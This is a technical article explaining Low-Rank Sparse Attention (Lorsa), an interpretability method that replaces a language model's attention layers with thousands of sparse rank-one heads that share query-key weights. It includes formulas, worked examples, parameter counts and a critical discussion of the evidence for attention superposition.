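# Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) as a Replacement for Multi-Head Attention

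## Attention heads and why they are hard to interpret

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, is a method for working out what the attention layers of a language model compute. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a substitute for each attention layer of a finished model. Each substitute is made of thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction, with only a few active at any one token. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Efficiency methods with similar names, such as Scatterbrain, instead approximate the attention matrix to save compute.

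### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. Only attention layers move information between tokens.

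The standard attention layer, multi-head self-attention (MHSA), consists of several heads that run in parallel. Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that He and colleagues studied, have 12 and 32 heads per layer. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. Each head $h$ has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, and the layer computes

$$A^h_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big((W_Q^h x_i)^\top W_K^h x_j\big)}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp\!\big((W_Q^h x_i)^\top W_K^h x_k\big)},\qquad \mathrm{MHSA}(x)_i=\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,W_O^h W_V^h x_j .$$

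The formula leaves out biases, normalisation, position information and a constant that scales the scores. The number $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to the earlier token $j$. For a given $i$, these numbers are never negative and add up to one. Textbooks usually describe the last step as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding the outputs, which is why one can talk about the contribution of a single head.

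In the formula, the query and key weights appear only in $A^h$ and form the QK circuit, which determines how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. The value and output weights appear only in the product $W_O^h W_V^h$ and form the OV circuit, which determines what the head reads from an attended token and what it writes. For example, suppose "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text and "Harry" appears again later. In an induction head, the QK circuit gives a high score to the token after the first "Harry", and the OV circuit copies that token's identity forward, which raises the probability of "Potter". This requires an earlier layer to have recorded at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry".

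If the attention pattern $A^h$ is held fixed, the rest of the head is linear in $x$. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to collect the patterns and then with those patterns fixed in place. This makes attention far easier to analyse, but it has a drawback discussed below.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most work in the field assumes that a network represents features, which are properties of its input such as "is written in French", as directions in its activation space. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes some interference when reading off a feature, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Superposition is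 a common explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that directions that do not overlap also produce polysemantic neurons if they do not line up with the neuron axes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features from the activations. It approximates an activation vector as $b+\sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are learned directions, $b$ is a constant vector and most of the strengths $f_i\ge 0$ are zero on any given input. A researcher then looks at the texts on which one $f_i$ is largest and tries to name the feature. Good evaluation scores should be treated with some caution, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

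A transcoder has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input, so it approximates the layer's computation. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes from January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the weights on both sides of a transcoder connect directly to the residual stream, which makes it much easier to trace how one feature affects another. The team had also barely started work on an attention version, a wide attention block with some pressure towards sparsity.

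### One head, several jobs

He et al. suppose that attention, too, has elementary operations, which they call attention units. Each unit is an interpretable transfer of information between tokens. Their attention superposition hypothesis is that a single original head carries several units and that a single unit can span several original heads. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

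Successor heads are a well-studied case. Gould et al. (2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each head on numbers, days, months and letters, and counted it as a successor head if, for more than half of the test tokens, it promoted the right successor above every other member of the series. These heads also handle acronyms, plain copying and "greater than" comparisons, according to He et al.

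Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) carried out a broader survey in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the attention layers of GPT-2 small and inspected by hand the ten learned features most strongly tied to each of its 144 heads. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that each does several unrelated things. The paper that introduced Lorsa cites a figure of over 90% from the same line of work as failed attempts at interpretation. That is harsher than the original result, because the inspectors could often tell what a polysemantic head was doing. With only ten features per head, the inspection was also more likely to miss some of a head's roles than to find roles it doesn't have.

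The clearest example of a head with several behaviours comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head that was already known to help track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. The head also connects the two parts of a year ("1" and "776" in 1776) and the pieces of a long word ("interpret" and "ability"). The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

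An attention head can carry unrelated signals without superposition, as Luger and colleagues make explicit. It writes into a space of many dimensions (64 in Pythia-160M), so it can write the signals along different directions, and later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

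### One job, several heads

One reason a model would spread a unit over several heads follows from the formula. What a head moves from token $j$ depends only on token $j$, because the OV circuit does not take the attending token as input. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they frequently found such errors in the heads of one-layer models.

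Adding heads can fix this, and each phrase doesn't need its own head. The table adds a third phrase, "keep … up appearances", and uses invented numbers. When head 1 attends fully to "keep", it adds 3 to the score of "mind", 2 to "appearances" and −1 to "bay". Head 2 does the same with "mind" and "bay" swapped.

| Current token | Attention to "keep", head 1 | Attention to "keep", head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "appearances" |
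|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | **3** | −1 | 2 |
| at | 0 | 1 | −1 | **3** | 2 |
| up | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | **2** |

Every token gets the right continuation, but no single head is responsible for "appearances". Someone who studied only head 1 would conclude that it promotes "mind" and, less strongly and for no apparent reason, "appearances".

Small models do learn something like this. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan studied one-layer transformers trained on random token sequences in which certain three-token patterns occurred more often than chance. They chose patterns that clash as just described, with the right output depending on which token is attending. When there were more of these patterns than heads, the model encoded each pattern across at least two heads.

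Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built a more abstract case in the January 2024 notes. They set up five "true" attention units, each with random, fixed OV weights $W_k$. For every training sample they drew a random residual stream over several tokens and a random attention pattern $A_k$ for each unit, with both patterns and OV weights highly sparse. The correct answer was the summed output of the five units, passed through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The model under training had only two heads. It received the five patterns and learned a matrix $M$ of two rows and five columns that blended them into two, and it blended the five OV weights with the same matrix. Multiplying this out shows what the model computes before the ReLU:

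$$\sum_{k,l} G_{kl}\sum_j A_{k,ij}\,W_l\,x_j,\qquad G=M^\top M .$$

The answer would be exact if $G$ were the identity matrix, with each unit's pattern paired only with its own OV weights. Two heads cannot achieve that, because $G$ has rank two at most and the identity here has rank five. Each unit corresponds to a column of $M$, which is a point in the plane, and wherever two of these points overlap, one unit's attention pattern carries some of the other unit's information. The model must arrange five points so that the overlaps add as little error as possible. The three researchers plotted the learned points and found a geometry much like the one in earlier toy models of feature superposition. The effect tended to vanish when the OV weights were dense, which makes sense because sparse weights confine each wrong term to a few output coordinates.

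He and colleagues cite this as a direct demonstration of attention superposition. It shows that training can find a shared arrangement and that this arrangement helps when units are sparse. But the experimenters built in the five units and supplied the attention patterns. The model had no queries, keys or softmax, and its blended patterns could even contain negative attention, which a real head cannot produce. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the QK circuits of a trained language model could learn such blends, or would have any reason to. Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

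Evidence from real models is indirect. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the results of all heads in a layer laid end to end, before the output matrix, so that every learned direction $d_i$ falls into one slice per head. The relative length of slice $k$,

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert},$$

estimates how much head $k$ contributes to writing feature $i$. He and colleagues point to features that several heads write together, and add that about a quarter of their own learned heads draw on several original ones. A shared output direction is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Two heads may write the same feature in different texts and for different reasons, which would be redundancy and no joint computation at all.

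In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues came closer to testing whether attention heads are in superposition. In an 18-layer model, they trained sparse features that move between tokens using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and compared them with features that were each restricted to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features linked tokens with no apparent relation. A more flexible model should do somewhat better whether or not superposition occurs, and the team called the result a moderate update in favour of the hypothesis. About a year later, Luger and colleagues, a group that includes Jermyn, still suspect that some units span several heads but state that they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They also doubt that the toy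 models, including their own, capture something that happens in real heads.

### What is missing from circuit analysis

The question matters most to people who trace how a model reaches an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders and draw a graph of which features influence which on a given prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had done, to keep those influences linear. The graph therefore accounts for the information that flows between tokens, but not for why the model moved it. In one of their prompts, the model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by steering attention, which their method does not explain. The graph leaves out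 even more for a multiple-choice question, because the model has to attend to one of the options and, as Jermyn and colleagues observe, all the interesting logic lies in that choice.

If an attention head carries several units, its attention pattern is a compromise among them, and He and colleagues warn that reading the pattern as the explanation of any one unit can mislead. They therefore give the substitute layer its own query and key weights instead of analysing those of the original heads directly.

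## How a rank-one sparse attention head works

A Lorsa layer receives the same vectors as the attention layer it replaces and has to predict that layer's output at every token. Unlike in an ordinary attention layer, each head condenses what it attends to into a single number, and at each token the layer keeps the numbers from only a few heads. "Sparse" refers to this small set of heads. In work on faster transformers, sparse attention usually means that each token attends to only a few others, but a Lorsa head applies an ordinary softmax over all earlier tokens.

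### The forward pass

The layer's input at token $i$ is $x_i$. In the usual setup, this is the residual stream after the normalisation step that precedes attention. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a page in the manual for OpenMOSS's software library, documents this setup. OpenMOSS is the Fudan University team that developed the method.

Head $h$ first gives a score to every token $j\le i$:

$$s^h_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)^\top W_K^h x_j}{\sqrt{d_{QK}}}.$$

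Here $d_{QK}$ is the dimension of the queries and keys, and its square root is the scaling constant omitted from the earlier MHSA formula. The same softmax as in an original head then turns the scores into attention weights $A^h_{ij}$.

The difference begins with the values. An original head multiplies $x_j$ by a matrix and gets a vector of 64 numbers in Pythia-160M, or 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. A Lorsa head takes the dot product of $x_j$ with one learned vector $w_v^h$ and gets one number. It then averages these numbers over the tokens, using the attention weights:

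$$v^h_j=w_v^h\cdot x_j,\qquad z^h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,v^h_j .$$

The average $z^h_i$ is the head's activation at token $i$. Every head computes one at every token. The layer then compares the activations of all its heads at token $i$, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. If $S_i$ is the set of heads that it keeps, the output is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{h\in S_i} z^h_i\,w_o^h ,$$

where $w_o^h$ is the head's output direction, which stays the same for every text. He and colleagues keep 64 of about 6,000 heads per layer for Pythia-160M and 128 of about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The selection starts afresh at each token, so a head may write at one token and be silent at the next.

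The formulas leave out two possible bias terms. The first is a constant vector that the library adds to the output by default, according to *Sparse Dictionary Models*, OpenMOSS's page on the settings Lorsa shares with SAEs and transcoders. The second is a bias $b_v$ on the value, which He and colleagues mention. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds exactly $b_v$ to $z$ wherever the head attends, so it has the same effect as the bias in an SAE's encoder.

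### Why only half of the head is low-rank

Putting the steps together gives

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{h\in S_i}\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\;w_o^h\,(w_v^h)^\top x_j .$$

The product $w_o^h (w_v^h)^\top$ is the head's OV matrix. In Pythia-160M it is 768 × 768, like the OV matrix $W_O^h W_V^h$ of an original head. But each of its columns is a multiple of $w_o^h$, so its rank is one, while the matrix of an original head can have rank up to 64. The "low-rank" in the method's name refers only to the rank of the OV matrix.

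Although each Lorsa head is restricted to rank one, a layer of them can still do what an original head does. Any matrix of rank 64 is a sum of 64 matrices of rank one, so 64 Lorsa heads with the same attention pattern could reproduce an original head exactly if the top-K step kept all of them. He and colleagues justify the restriction by assuming that features are directions. If that holds, a head that reads along one direction and writes along one direction should handle one or a few features at each end. It may handle more than one because feature directions overlap under superposition, so $w_v$ also picks up a little of many features besides the intended one.

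A rank-one head also cannot copy arbitrary tokens. In the "Harry Potter" example, the original induction head copies whichever token followed the earlier "Harry", so it will copy a different token in another text. Only the amount of a Lorsa head's output varies, so it can raise the probability of "Potter", or of surnames in general, by more or by less. Copying in general therefore requires many heads, each for one word or one kind of word, which is one reason a layer needs thousands of them. In Pythia-160M, for instance, He and colleagues found an induction head just for "you".

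The same head shows why the QK circuit needs more room. It has one thing to write, but it has many occasions on which to write it. If the current token is "thank", the head should look for an earlier "you" that came after "thank", and if the current token is "with", for one that came after "with". Suppose that queries and keys had only one dimension. The score would then be a product of two numbers,

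$$s_{ij}=(a\cdot x_i)\,(b\cdot x_j),$$

so each earlier token would have a single number $b\cdot x_j$ attached to it, and the attending token could only scale it or flip its sign. Whichever token is attending, the highest score would go either to the earlier token with the largest number or to the one with the smallest. That leaves two possible favourites in a given stretch of text, which is too few for matching "thank" with "thank", "with" with "with" and "do" with "do".

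He and colleagues write that one-dimensional QK circuits would be ideal but that they gave them up for practical reasons. When they gave Lorsa's queries and keys fewer than the 64 dimensions of Pythia-160M's original heads, at a fixed number of parameters, the replacement became much less accurate. They therefore kept the original dimension and let groups of Lorsa heads share query and key weights to limit the number of parameters. They take the result as a sign that attention units may need several QK dimensions, but they also list the lack of one-dimensional QK circuits as a limitation that later work might overcome. The argument above supports the need for several dimensions in induction, but it provides little evidence about heads with a simpler rule for where to attend.

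### A worked example

Take a text of three tokens and a layer with four Lorsa heads, A to D, of which it keeps $K=2$. All four output directions have length one. At the third token, heads A and B have the same attention pattern but different value vectors $w_v$:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, A and B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value, head A | 0 | 5 | 1 | |
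| Contribution, head A | 0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | **3.7** |
| Value, head B | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| Contribution, head B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | **0.4** |

The activations of A and B are 3.7 and 0.4. Let those of C and D be 1.9 and −0.6. The two largest belong to A and C, so the layer's output at the third token is

$$\hat y_3=3.7\,w_o^A+1.9\,w_o^C .$$

Head B leaves no trace in this output, although its activation is positive. At another token, with weaker competition, 0.4 might be enough.

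He and colleagues call the rows of contributions the z pattern. Each attended token contributes one term $A_{ij}v_j$, and the terms add up exactly to the activation $z_i$. For head A, the z pattern and the attention pattern lead to much the same conclusion, because nearly all of the activation comes from token 2. For head B, 70% of the attention goes to token 2, but that token contributes nothing because its value is zero. Head B's small activation comes equally from tokens 1 and 3, so someone who looked only at the attention pattern would wrongly attribute it to token 2.

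Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend somewhere. Language models often have heads that attend heavily to the first token of a text, which is called an attention sink. If the value at that token is close to zero, this attention has almost no effect on the output, and the z pattern leaves it out. Unlike an attention weight, a contribution can also be negative, which means that the attended token lowers the activation. The z pattern is the standard view of a head in the tools built for Lorsa. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, an online browser for the Lorsa heads of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, it appears when the user points at a token that activates a head strongly.

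A contribution of zero does not mean that the token made no difference, however. Suppose that head B could not attend to token 2. The softmax would then divide the weight between the other two tokens in the same proportion as before, one third and two thirds, and the activation would rise from 0.4 to

$$\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot 1\approx 1.33 .$$

Token 2 contributes nothing to head B's activation, but the attention it receives reduces that activation to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. The z pattern takes the attention weights as given and shows how much each token contributed. Explaining the weights themselves requires analyzing the QK circuit, which computes them.

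### Making activations comparable

The example set the length of every output direction to one, but training does not guarantee this. Doubling $w_o$ and halving $w_v$ halves $z$ but leaves the head's output $z\,w_o$ unchanged, so the size of $z$ alone is a poor measure of how much a head writes. If $w_o^B$ had length 10, head B's activation of 0.4 would produce a vector of length 4, longer than head A's vector of length 3.7.

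He and colleagues remove this ambiguity by moving the length into the value side:

$$w_v\leftarrow w_v\lVert w_o\rVert,\qquad b_v\leftarrow b_v\lVert w_o\rVert,\qquad w_o\leftarrow \frac{w_o}{\lVert w_o\rVert}.$$

After rescaling, the absolute value of $z$ is the length of the vector the head would add to the output, and activations of different heads are on the same scale. They say the rescaled model makes identical predictions. With a top-K step, this is only true if the layer already ranked its heads by the rescaled numbers. Otherwise head B, now at 4, would push head C out of the selection and change the output. By default, the library prevents this, as OpenMOSS explains, by multiplying each activation by the length of the output direction before the selection and dividing by it again afterwards. This also removes an incentive during training to make output directions longer and activations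 smaller.

### Negative activations and other selection rules

The top-K step ranks activations by signed value, not magnitude. In the example, head D, at −0.6, therefore comes last, behind head B, whose activation is smaller in magnitude. With $K=4$, the layer would have kept head D, which would have subtracted $0.6\,w_o^D$ from the output. He et al. prevent this by applying a ReLU to the activations so that, like those of SAE features, they are never negative. They report that the ReLU hardly affects training, because with thousands of heads and a reasonable $K$, the largest activations are almost always positive.

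A head can therefore move the output only one way along its direction. If the original layer sometimes raises the probability of a word and sometimes lowers it, the replacement needs at least two heads for that word, which makes each head easier to describe.

Top-K also gives every token the same number of heads, regardless of how much the original attention layer does there. The library offers BatchTopK and JumpReLU as alternatives. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more heads than others. JumpReLU replaces the ranking with a separate learned threshold for each head's activation. Whether head C writes anything at a token then depends only on head C, whereas under top-K it also depends on how strong A, B and D are there.

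### Position and grouped queries

The attention formula above contains no information about the order of the tokens, apart from what the vectors $x_j$ happen to carry. Many current models supply it with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{QK}}},$$

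and since two rotations partly cancel, position affects the score only through the distance $i-j$. He and colleagues apply the same rotations to the queries and keys of the Lorsa heads. The values stay as they are. (RoPE rotates coordinates in pairs, so a query with one dimension could not take part in it at all.)

OpenMOSS strongly recommends copying the original model's position settings exactly, because wrong settings make the original attention patterns harder to learn. For instance, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 adjust the rotation speeds to handle longer texts, and the OpenMOSS library has separate settings for this. The library can also normalise queries and keys after the projection, as its Qwen3-1.7B example does.

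Lorsa does not need to imitate grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Models such as Llama-3.1-8B use it to save memory when generating text. He and colleagues deliberately leave this grouping out of Lorsa and state that this does not hurt performance. That is plausible, because grouping only restricts which weights the original layer can have, and a replacement without the restriction can still compute the same thing. A mistake in the rotations is more serious, since it changes which attention patterns are easy to express.

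### Comparison with SAE and transcoder features

SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa all output a sparse sum of learned directions, but they compute the strength of each direction differently. The SAE in the table is trained on the output of an attention layer, which makes it the most similar to Lorsa.

| | Input | Target | Source of nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Attention output at one token | The same vector | ReLU or top-K |
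| Transcoder feature | MLP input at one token | MLP output at that token | ReLU or top-K |
| Lorsa head | Attention input at the token and all earlier ones | Attention output at the token | Softmax over tokens, then top-K over heads |

SAEs and transcoders compute feature strengths with the same formula, for example $\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x+b_e)$, and OpenMOSS notes that they share code in the library. Lorsa needs separate code. Its activations depend on several tokens at once, so it must train on whole sequences, whereas an SAE can train on individual vectors in any order.

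An SAE on attention outputs sees only the result, after the original heads have already mixed the tokens. One can still trace a feature back to individual tokens, because the attention output is itself a sum over heads and tokens. If $e$ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix, its strength before the bias and the nonlinearity is

$$e\cdot\mathrm{MHSA}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_h A^h_{ij}\;e^\top W_O^h W_V^h x_j .$$

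The inner sum is the contribution of token $j$. This split is called direct feature attribution, and Kissane et al. used it to study their attention SAEs. It resembles a z pattern, but it contains the attention patterns of all the original heads (12 in Pythia-160M). When several heads contribute to a feature, one cannot find out why the information came from token $j$ by examining a single QK circuit. A Lorsa head has exactly one QK circuit, which it may share with other heads. He et al. see this as Lorsa's main advantage over the SAE for units that several original heads carry out together.

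They also compare a Lorsa head to a gated transcoder that reads from many positions. In a gated design, one set of weights determines whether a feature is on and another determines how strong it is. Here the QK circuit would be the gate and $w_v$ the ordinary linear encoder. The comparison is helpful but loose, because a gate is normally open or shut for each feature separately, while attention weights take any value between zero and one, and raising the weight on one token lowers the weights on others.

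The difference also shows in how one feature influences another. Suppose that a transcoder feature in an early layer is active with strength $f_j$ at token $j$ and writes along the direction $d$. Its direct contribution to a transcoder feature in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$f_j\,(d\cdot e'),$$

where $e'$ is the later feature's encoder direction. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the dot product is the same for every input, so one can read the connection between two features off the weights without running the model. The contribution to a Lorsa head at a later token $i$, leaving aside normalisation, is

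$$A_{ij}\,f_j\,(d\cdot w_v).$$

The second dot product is as fixed as the first, but the attention weight depends on the text. The weights $w_v$ and $w_o$ therefore show what a head would move and in what form, while finding out whether it moves anything from $j$ to $i$ requires running the model.

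## Shared query-key weights and the cost of the layer

A Lorsa layer for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 heads but only 256 attention patterns. Each group of 128 heads shares one pair of query and key matrices (a QK pair), so all the heads in a group attend to the same tokens with the same weights. They differ only in what they read from those tokens and what they write. He and colleagues introduced this sharing to save parameters, and without it the layer would be far too large to train.

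### Counting the parameters

Let $d$ be the width of the residual stream, $D$ the QK dimension and $G$ the number of heads that share a QK pair. A head needs $d$ numbers for its value vector $w_v$ and $d$ for its output direction $w_o$. The QK pair has $2dD$ numbers, which the group splits among its members, so the count per head is

$$2d+\frac{2dD}{G}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B has $d=4{,}096$ and $D=128$. If every head had its own QK pair ($G=1$), each head would need $258d$ parameters, or about 1.06 million. A layer of 32,768 such heads would have 34.6 billion parameters, more than four times the whole language model's total. Sharing each pair among 128 heads ($G=128$) reduces this to $4d$ parameters per head and 537 million for the layer.

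By default, He and colleagues set $G$ equal to $D$, so the layer always has $4d$ parameters per head. A head with its own one-dimensional queries and keys would also have $4d$ parameters. The same total number of parameters can therefore provide either 32,768 very simple attention patterns or 256 patterns of the original complexity.

Sharing also reduces the number of patterns to compute. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each pattern is a table of 1,024 × 1,024 attention weights, nearly half of them zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Sharing reduces the total number of entries in these tables, for one layer and one text, from 34 billion to 268 million.

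Jermyn and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team had earlier tried a similar design. They trained a wide attention layer to imitate an original one, with a penalty that pushed both the QK and the OV circuit of each head towards low rank. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the team found it hard to scale the layer efficiently to large numbers of heads and moved on to simpler experiments. The team also had many loss functions and settings to choose from and no clear measure for comparing them.

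The table gives the two configurations that He and colleagues mainly studied. Its exact head and parameter counts are calculated from their rounded figures and the models' widths.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 4,096 |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| QK pairs in the Lorsa layer | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Lorsa heads per QK pair | 64 | 128 |
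| Heads kept per token ($K$) | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.4 million | 67 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa layer | 18.9 million | 537 million |

In both models, the Lorsa layer has eight QK pairs for each original head and eight times the parameters. Later set-ups vary these numbers. The Lorsa layers that Neuronpedia hosts for Qwen3-1.7B have about 16,000 heads, also eight times the model's width, and keep 64 of them per token. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a tool that uses these layers.

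### How few dimensions and patterns are enough

The loss of accuracy below 64 QK dimensions, mentioned earlier, appeared in a test on Pythia-160M with texts of 256 and 1,024 tokens. He and colleagues allowed $4d$ parameters per head and made the layer four times the size of the original, giving 3,072 Lorsa heads. A QK dimension of 64 then allows 48 QK pairs. Halving the dimension to 32 doubles the number of pairs to 96, but the extra attention patterns did not make up for the lost dimensions. Accuracy also fell as the dimension was reduced to 64 from higher values, though less steeply.

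The drop need not mean that attention units require several QK dimensions. The score in an original head is a sum over its dimensions, and the softmax exponentiates that sum:

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{64} q_{i,m}\,k_{j,m}\Big)=\prod_{m=1}^{64}\exp\big(q_{i,m}\,k_{j,m}\big).$$

All 64 dimensions jointly determine one attention pattern, and adding up patterns that each use fewer dimensions generally cannot reproduce it. Suppose an original head carries several units that each need only one or two dimensions. The head's output still reflects the joint pattern, including any interference between the units. Lorsa is trained to match that output, so using fewer than 64 dimensions could reduce its accuracy.

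He and colleagues also varied the number of QK pairs, and so how many heads share each one. Moderate sharing hardly affected accuracy, while the computation needed for the QK circuits fell in proportion. Accuracy dropped sharply once there were fewer QK pairs than original heads. This would be expected, since reproducing twelve original heads with different attention patterns generally takes at least twelve patterns. Twelve are enough in principle if the top-K step leaves enough heads active.

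From these two tests they derive two lower limits for anyone who trains a Lorsa layer:

- The QK dimension must be at least the dimension of the original heads.
- The number of QK pairs must be at least the number of original heads.

Together, the limits mean the replacement's QK circuits cannot be smaller than those of the original layer. Both published configurations use the minimum dimension and eight times the minimum number of pairs.

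OpenMOSS repeats the second limit in its library manual. The manual suggests starting with a number of QK pairs equal to the number of original heads times the layer's expansion factor, which is the number of Lorsa heads divided by the model's width. For Qwen3-1.7B, which has 16 heads per layer, the manual's own example uses 65,536 Lorsa heads. The suggested starting point would then be 512 QK pairs, but the example uses only 16, so 4,096 heads share each attention pattern. The queries and keys take up about 3% of the layer's parameters, compared with half in the two published configurations. The example illustrates the settings and comes with no accuracy figures.

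### Reusing the original queries and keys

If the dimension stays the same and heads share their patterns, one could copy the query and key weights of the original heads. He et al. tried this and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the original output, so 0 is perfect.

| Query and key weights | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
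| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and frozen | 12.4% |

The first two results are nearly the same, so a good starting point makes little difference to final accuracy. Freezing the original weights, however, makes the replacement worse. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something in its QK circuits that the original weights do not contain.

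The conclusion holds, but the effect is modest. The error is about a tenth larger with frozen weights than with trained ones, and the original patterns alone explain 87.6% of the variance. It is also unclear why training helps. A layer with more QK pairs than original heads presumably starts with several copies of each original pair. Frozen copies stay identical, so the layer has no more distinct patterns than the original, while training lets the copies diverge. The improvement could therefore come from patterns that separate the units more cleanly, or simply from having more patterns to fit with. A fairer comparison would freeze the original weights in one layer and train the same number of distinct patterns in another.

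### Are these really separate heads?

He and colleagues acknowledge that a sharing group is almost identical to an original head, apart from the sparsity. The formulas make this plain. Stack the value vectors of group $g$ as the rows of a matrix $V_g$, and its output directions as the columns of a matrix $O_g$. The group then writes

$$O_g\,M_i\,V_g\sum_{j\le i}A^g_{ij}\,x_j$$

at token $i$, where $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each head that the top-K step keeps and a 0 for each head that it drops. Without $M_i$, this is the formula for an ordinary attention head. Even the sizes match, because a group in Llama has 128 value dimensions and so does an original head. One could therefore describe the whole Lorsa layer as an ordinary attention layer with 256 heads and a top-K step on its value dimensions. On that description, a "Lorsa head" is one value dimension.

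The top-K step, however, greatly reduces how much of the layer is active at each token. An original head in Llama can use all of its 128 value dimensions at every token. The Lorsa layer keeps only 128 heads active across 256 groups, an average of half a head per group. In Pythia-160M, the average is two thirds of a head.

The selection step also gives individual value dimensions a meaning that they lack in an original head. There, replacing $W_V$ with $R\,W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $R$, changes the value dimensions but not the output. With $M_i$ between the two matrices, such a replacement generally does change the output, because the choice of dimensions affects which ones are kept. Training therefore has to find directions that reproduce the output when only a few are active.

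But one could also look for such directions in the values of each original head and leave its queries and keys unchanged. Anthropic's team had already tried something like this on the OV circuits of successor heads. He and colleagues offer three observations as evidence that Lorsa does more: heads in a group often do related but distinct things, some groups show no clear common theme, and the frozen weights performed worse.

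The heads do distinct things, which is good evidence that the sparse value dimensions are interpretable. It is weaker evidence that they are separate heads, because value dimensions of an ordinary head could also do distinct things. For example, in layer 15 of Llama, He and colleagues found one head (number 3,646) that responds in additions when the second number ends in 2, and another (number 3,648) that responds when it ends in 4. In the current library, consecutive heads share a QK pair. If the published heads follow the same numbering, these two belong to the same group and have identical attention patterns. They would then amount to a single operation that attends to the second number and reads its last digit, with different value dimensions for different digits.

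Jermyn and colleagues found independent evidence of such families in language models. Many of the sparse features they trained formed clusters with almost the same mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, so the features in a cluster can share one pattern with little loss. The clusters were often interpretable. One consisted of induction features, and another of features that track position in a sentence or clause.

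The cluster sizes are a problem for Lorsa, however, because its groups all have the same size. Jermyn and colleagues found that cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no typical size, and they found much the same in a separate analysis that covered two layers at once. They had expected two kinds of attention feature: simple associations that need one value dimension, and copying operations that need many. In Lorsa, a large family of units has to spread over several groups, which is harmless, but small families may have to share a group with unrelated ones.

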